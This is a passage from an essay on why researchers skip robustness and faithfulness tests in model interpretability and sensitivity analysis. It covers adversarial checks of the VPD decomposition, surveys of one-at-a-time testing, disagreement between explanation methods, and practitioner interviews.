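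The main criticism of SPD is that random ablation is too weak a test. Suppose SPD classifies 1,000 parts as unimportant, and half of them add 0.01 each to the output while the other half subtract 0.01 each. Reducing every part by a random amount typically changes the output by about 0.09, because the effects mostly cancel, but removing only the 500 positive parts changes it by 5. Random sampling is very unlikely to produce that combination, for much the same reason that it misses super weights.

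In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of the earlier method and add an adversary to the training. At each step, the adversary uses gradients to search for the most damaging reductions of the supposedly unimportant parts. They applied the new version, VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and decomposed the 28 million outside its token embeddings. This gave about 10,000 active parts, of which the model used an average of 205 at each token.

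Keeping only the parts with an importance above zero raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model reached that loss after about 12% of its training, so the selected parts omit much of what it learned. VPD is also only partly resistant to its own adversary. The table shows how far the output moved from the original, in KL divergence, as the adversary searched for longer.

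| Adversary's search steps | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition doesn't have to withstand every possible attack. Still, at 160 steps, the parts that VPD classifies as unimportant can be combined to wreck the output. A model with 8 billion weights would be about 120 times as large as this one.

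## Why these tests are often skipped

Computing time can't be the only reason people skip these tests. Nobody can test every weight in a large model, but many useful tests take very little time. Ranking GPT-2 small's backup heads took under six seconds on one graphics processor, and scaling every group of weights in ACE2-ERA5 takes about half a minute.

### One input at a time in published studies

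The best count of what people do comes from conventional simulation models. For *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) searched for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty in the title, abstract or keywords, and found about 6,000. They selected the 20 most cited in each of 19 subject areas. Some papers appeared in more than one list, and the review covered 324. They discarded 44 that contained no sensitivity analysis or varied only one input, which left 280.

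For each paper, the review recorded whether the method was global or changed one input at a time, and whether the model was linear. It counted gradients at a single point as one-at-a-time tests, even when an adjoint computes them all at once. It counted Morris screening as global because that method repeats the one-at-a-time test from several starting points.

| Method of sensitivity analysis | Share of the 280 papers |
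|---|---|
| Global | 41% |
| One input at a time | 34% |
| Unclear, or no sensitivity analysis | 25% |

Changing one input at a time is enough for a linear model, where each input has the same effect everywhere. But only 7% of the papers used a clearly linear model, and 61% used a clearly nonlinear one.

The paper's abstract gives the share of papers that failed to explore the inputs properly as 42%, but its conclusion gives "up to 65%". The 65% is hard to reconcile with the table, since counting every unclear or missing analysis as inadequate gives only 59%. The 34% is the safest figure to use because it includes only papers that clearly changed one input at a time.

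Saltelli and colleagues use geometry to show how much a test misses when it changes one input at a time. Suppose every input can range from 0 to 1 and the test starts with all of them at 1/2. The test then stays within the largest ball that fits inside the cube of possible inputs. This ball fills about half of the cube with three inputs but 0.25% with ten, and the test covers only a few lines within it. For y = min(1, x1 + x2), such a test never reaches the corner where both inputs are 0, which is the only place where y is 0.

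Practice varies between fields. In computer science, 21 of the 33 papers used a global method and 9 changed one input at a time. In Earth and planetary sciences, which rely on large simulations, 11 of the 43 papers used a global method and 13 changed one input at a time.

The review probably makes practice look better than it is. Saltelli and colleagues chose highly cited papers, which they expect to be more careful than average, and a rougher text search of many more papers found that a smaller share used global methods. The search also returned only papers that mentioned sensitivity analysis, so it doesn't show how many modellers did none. But the sample ends in 2017, and habits may have improved since.

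### Climate networks and machine-learning papers

In a paper on neural networks in climate science, O'Loughlin and colleagues classified 178 publications on AI and machine learning from three major journals. They counted 132 (74%) as "black box applications". Papers that tried to explain a model or build an interpretable one first appeared in these journals in 2020.

They warn that this wasn't a systematic survey. The database they used didn't yet include *Artificial Intelligence for the Earth Systems*, a journal that seems especially likely to publish such work. The true share of black-box applications could therefore be lower, though only a large number of missing papers would change the overall picture.

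It's harder to say how many machine-learning papers include ablations. *AblationBench* (2025) reports that between 2023 and 2025, 48% of submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, received at least one review that mentioned ablation, and about one review in five mentioned it. But a reviewer may be praising a paper's ablation or pointing out that it has none, so these figures measure reviewers' interest in ablations, not how many papers include them.

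Most of these ablations also have a different purpose from the ones in GPT-2. Researchers who build a new system remove or replace one of its design features, often retrain the system, and see whether its score drops. This shows whether the feature was worth adding, but it usually doesn't show what a trained part computes.

Even for that purpose, people often do too little. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, lists reporting ablations for only one random seed and one set of conditions as a common failure. It also warns that a clean ablation doesn't show that the components are independent, or that all the remaining ones are necessary. For example, the name movers in GPT-2 small and their backups aren't independent.

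A large share of papers about explaining models apparently don't check that their explanations are right. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 56% claimed to test faithfulness, which means whether an explanation matches what the model does. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22, so the percentages are rough.

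### What practitioners say

Four studies asked people who build or study machine-learning systems about their difficulties. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021) draws on interviews with 17 people, mostly at startups and other companies with limited resources. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 14 people at 11 companies, most of them German. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners.

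| Difficulty | People who mentioned it | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Methods give conflicting explanations | 21 of 25 | Krishna and colleagues |
| Explaining results to non-technical people | 10 of 14 | Habiba and colleagues |
| No standard approach | 7 of 14 | Habiba and colleagues |
| Limited resources | 3 of 14 | Habiba and colleagues |
| Not knowing how to check an explanation | 15 of 34 | Moshkovitz and colleagues |
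| Fitting explanations into their work | 13 of 34 | Moshkovitz and colleagues |
| Choosing a method's settings | 9 of 34 | Moshkovitz and colleagues |
| Choosing a method | 8 of 34 | Moshkovitz and colleagues |

Limited resources came up less often in these studies than one might expect, but the studies cover explainability in general, which mostly means input perturbation, Shapley values and gradients. Ablating attention heads or weights usually takes more work than those methods. Krishna and colleagues and Moshkovitz and colleagues also recruited only people who had already used explanation methods, so their results are weak evidence about people who never tried them. Many people with these difficulties ran the tests anyway, so a difficulty isn't necessarily a reason for skipping a test.

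### Compute and money

A lack of money is a good reason to skip tests that require retraining. Hopkins and Booth interviewed an engineering director at a pet-care startup that trains a model on videos of dogs. Each time the company retrained the model with new data, its performance could drop unpredictably. Training several models on the same data and comparing them would have helped, but the company couldn't afford it. Only the organization in the study most like a big technology company did this.

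Researchers face the same limit but rarely say so in print. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) do so in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of which attention heads become important when a language model learns to reason through mathematics problems. They used EAP-IG to find the relevant heads at many training checkpoints. Circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features might have separated the different jobs a single head does, but the researchers called them impractical because each checkpoint would need its own autoencoders. They did include a smaller analysis with such features and left out only the version repeated across checkpoints, which seems reasonable.

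The computation required is a weaker excuse for missing controls. Park and colleagues zeroed roughly 5 to 10 heads in two models and measured the models' scores on four tests. The table shows the results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions.

| Heads removed | Smaller model (1.5 billion parameters) | Larger model (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 40.0% |
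| Heads that appeared with reasoning training | 26.6% | 53.3% |
| Heads found only in the original model's circuit | 30.0% | 53.3% |
| Heads from a circuit for trivia questions | 0% | 50.0% |

Removing the reasoning heads lowered the smaller model's score by one question out of 30, but the same kind of ablation raised the larger model's score by four questions. Removing the trivia heads hurt the smaller model's mathematics far more than removing the supposed reasoning heads did.

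These results are too noisy to support the claim that the new heads matter for reasoning. The control heads all came from other circuits, so the comparison doesn't show what happens after removing random heads. Removing several random sets of heads and repeating the runs would have made the results much easier to interpret, and neither requires training. The researchers had already computed circuits for a long series of training checkpoints, so they could probably have run these controls if they had analysed fewer checkpoints.

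For tests that don't involve retraining, there is usually an option that takes less compute, such as ranking the components with gradients and ablating only those at the top. This doesn't find every component that matters, but it's much better than no test.

### Too many parts to test

The number of combinations is a good reason not to test them all. Portone and colleagues, for example, left out total Sobol indices because they require many samples.

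Having many inputs or weights is a poor reason to skip testing, because a test can treat many of them as one group. Climate researchers did this when they reduced the 456 million weights of ACE2-ERA5 to 35 groups. Scholbeck and colleagues note that sensitivity analysts have grouped inputs for decades, while machine-learning researchers only recently began to do so when measuring the importance of inputs. Researchers can report the limits of grouping along with the result.

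### No access to the model

Some people can't run a test because another company owns the model. The head of analytics at a small real-estate company told Hopkins and Booth that the company had stopped using proprietary models because they were hard to inspect when something went wrong. Similarly, Krishna and colleagues note that people often want to explain models they can't retrain, which rules out ROAR, a test that removes pixels and retrains the network.

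Without the weights, a user can't ablate a head, compute a gradient or scale a layer, even with methods that need less compute. It's also hard to choose a realistic replacement value, or to tell whether an altered input resembles the training data, without access to that data.

Input perturbation is still possible without a model's weights, because it needs only the model's outputs. Kang and colleagues used SPEX to find the combination of words that misled GPT-4o mini, whose weights OpenAI hasn't released, in the trolley problem. Rauba and colleagues compare sampled answers, so their method doesn't need the model's probabilities either. The main obstacle is then the price of the queries. Thousands of runs per prompt may be too expensive, but deleting a few suspicious sentences takes only a few runs.

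### Methods that disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The disagreement evidently hadn't stopped them from running the tests, but the problem was deciding what to do with the results.

The disagreements can be severe. Krishna and colleagues trained a network to classify news articles and compared the 11 words that each of six explanation methods ranked as most important. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same rank in both lists. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well when both hid the same regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But for single pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

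In a second study, 25 people compared pairs of explanations for a network's predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. When participants thought two explanations disagreed, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was an option, and the gradient multiplied by the input 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory, stability or publication date. Another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better.

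Intuition is a bad way to choose between explanations of a model. If the model relies on something it shouldn't, a correct explanation will look wrong, so someone who always picks the more plausible explanation will tend to discard the ones that reveal faults.

Krishna and colleagues also asked how participants deal with disagreements in their own work. Of the fourteen who had encountered them, seven relied on a favourite method or a rule of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. O'Loughlin and colleagues cite the study's finding that 86% of responses involved arbitrary rules or no answer, but that figure appears to represent 12 of these 14 people.

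Sensitivity analysts seem to have less trouble with disagreement between methods. *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (2025) compared global methods on three simulators of differing complexity and found that they generally ranked the inputs similarly. The range chosen for each parameter was particularly important for all the methods.

The difference is probably because global methods with the same ranges measure similar things, while explanation methods often don't. For y = min(1, x1 + x2) with both inputs at 1, each input has a gradient of zero and a Shapley value of 1/2. Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The disagreement between EAP-IG and RelP in language models may have a similar cause.

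Disagreement between methods is therefore a good reason not to trust a single ranking, but it doesn't justify skipping the test. It helps to decide on the question before choosing the method. A researcher who wants to know what happens when a particular input or head is missing can remove it and observe the effect. This takes few runs if it is done only for the parts on which the methods disagree.

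### No agreed replacement value

Choosing a replacement value causes a similar problem, although the table doesn't list it directly. The closest entries are the lack of a standard approach and the difficulty of choosing a method's settings. Moshkovitz and colleagues give LIME as an example of the second. Its user has to decide how large a neighbourhood around the input to consider, but it isn't clear what aspect of the explanation this setting is meant to control.

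The concern that results depend on the replacement value is justified. In GPT-2 small, changing the value changed which components looked important, and in the climate model NeuralGCM, halving some weights worked better than zeroing them. But researchers can test without agreeing on one value. They can use zeros, averages and values from other inputs, which takes three times as many runs. If all three lead to the same conclusion, the choice hardly matters, and readers ought to be told if they don't.

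### Results that nobody uses

Moshkovitz and colleagues write that explanations "rarely influence real-world workflows" and that people often generate and then discard them. Thirteen of the 34 participants in their own survey had trouble fitting explanations into their work, but 15 said the methods had helped significantly and another 11 said they had helped moderately. The researchers note that people who found the methods useful may have been more likely to answer. They also cite earlier work in which people were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

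Interviews suggest that whether these tests are skipped depends on who receives the results. A data scientist at a pet-care company told Hopkins and Booth that LIME and measures of feature importance hadn't helped the company's end users. A consulting firm showed its customers Shapley values to increase their trust, but the customers didn't know how to interpret them. Ten of the 14 people in the study by Habiba and colleagues described similar trouble with non-technical audiences.

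Developers have more use for such tests because they can change the model. One shopping company trained its recommendation system to get more clicks, and the system began to recommend blurry pictures and "weird" content. The team then tested the system's behaviour more strictly. Tests of the climate models were also most useful when they led to a repair, such as removing the convection network's upper-atmosphere inputs or halving the wind weights in NeuralGCM.

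Skipping a test is sensible if no possible result would change what anyone does. But people should check whether that is true before skipping it, since a test can seem useless only because nobody has decided what to do if it finds something.

Explanations are also hard to use when people don't know whether to believe them, which was one of the two most common difficulties in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues. Only 12 of the 34 participants used quantitative measures to check their explanations. Fifteen compared them with expert knowledge, and eight either didn't check faithfulness or assumed it. Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge is valuable when that knowledge provides an independent reference, as it did for the convection network. Otherwise, the comparison has the same weakness as choosing an explanation by intuition.

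### Good scores and low stakes

Some people skip these tests because the model works well and its mistakes seem to have minor consequences. Six of the people Hopkins and Booth interviewed were fairly comfortable with black boxes, particularly when they thought the potential for harm was low. One said they "don't mind the unknown of black box" but would mind if it caused harm.

An executive at a medical diagnostics startup gave a more detailed defence. The executive believed the test results would carry over to real use because the company's training and test images came from the same devices. Explanations also seemed unnecessary to the executive because a human makes the final diagnosis. The executive considered a mistake "low risk" because it might mean a patient has a $300 procedure when one costing $50 to $60 would have been enough.

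Hopkins and Booth object that people often defer to a model's prediction even when they would have done better alone, so the human check is weaker than it seems. They add that a patient who gets an unnecessary procedure might not consider the risk low. Using the same devices for training and testing also doesn't protect the company if a clinic buys a new scanner.

Still, the argument is sometimes right. A high score on new data from the same source is good evidence that a model will do well on more data of that kind. For recommending shirts, that may be enough. O'Loughlin and colleagues call this instrumental understanding and regard it as a prerequisite for explaining a model's behaviour.

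A test score is much less informative once conditions change or the model's outputs affect its later inputs. The convection networks inside climate models had good offline scores but still crashed. Low forecast error also didn't guarantee correct sensitivities, even in a simple simulated fluid. Anyone who wants to edit a model, use it for a new purpose or run it in a loop therefore needs more than a test score.

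Four interviewees were optimistic that looking at enough examples of inputs and outputs would show them how a model behaves. This informal kind of input perturbation takes very little effort and can catch obvious failures, such as blurry pictures. But it finds only problems that somebody thinks to look for, and it can't show which internal part causes them. One interviewee who was otherwise unworried about black boxes suggested, as a sensible minimum, that nobody should write a model with "no idea how to tell when something goes wrong".

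### Motives that researchers suspect

People may also have reasons that they don't mention, or don't notice. Saltelli and colleagues suggest several, which they describe as speculation:

- Every field has its own modelling customs, so bad practice can survive without much criticism.
- Many scientists confuse sensitivity analysis with uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain a prediction is without tracing the uncertainty to particular inputs.
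- Global methods require statistical training that some researchers lack.
- Researchers copy the methods in highly cited papers, including the bad ones.
- A thorough analysis may reveal an embarrassingly wide range of possible results.

The evidence for these explanations is uneven. Confusion between uncertainty and sensitivity analysis is real, since 24 of the 280 papers contained only an uncertainty analysis. Copying is plausible too, because a third of the highly cited papers used one-at-a-time tests that others could imitate. Fear of the result is the hardest motive to check, because few people would tell an interviewer that they skipped a test for that reason.

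Saltelli and colleagues also mention that changing many inputs together makes a simulation more likely to crash. This may discourage people from running the test, but a crash often reveals a programming error, which is a good reason to run it.

### Two fields that grew apart

Another explanation, from Scholbeck and colleagues, is that machine learning developed largely independently of sensitivity analysis. The mathematics behind Sobol indices goes back to a 1948 paper by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. In 2001, machine-learning researchers redeveloped a related idea as *partial dependence*, which shows how a model's average prediction changes as one input varies. More recently, they introduced an "ablation analysis" that changes the settings of a training procedure step by step, which Scholbeck and colleagues find strikingly similar to existing one-at-a-time methods. Both fields also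 worked on Shapley values.

This history probably explains some of the duplicated work, and perhaps why many machine-learning papers test a model from only one starting point. It can't explain most of the skipped tests, because knowing that better methods exist evidently isn't enough to make researchers use them. Sensitivity analysis is an established field with its own textbooks and conferences, and the European Union officially requires it when assessing policies. Yet a third of the highly cited papers on the subject changed one input at a time, mostly in models that weren't clearly linear.

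Machine-learning researchers couldn't simply adopt the standard methods of sensitivity analysis, because the number of model runs needed to estimate Sobol indices grows with the number of inputs. But they could easily adopt some of its habits, such as repeating a test from several starting points, grouping the inputs and stating the range over which each one varies.

Convenience may matter more than knowledge or cost. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked how people had chosen their explanation method, 18 of the 34 said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and only 10 mentioned rigorous research behind it. If people mostly use what is easy, adding random controls and several replacement values to the default settings of popular software would probably do more good than publishing another paper that recommends care.
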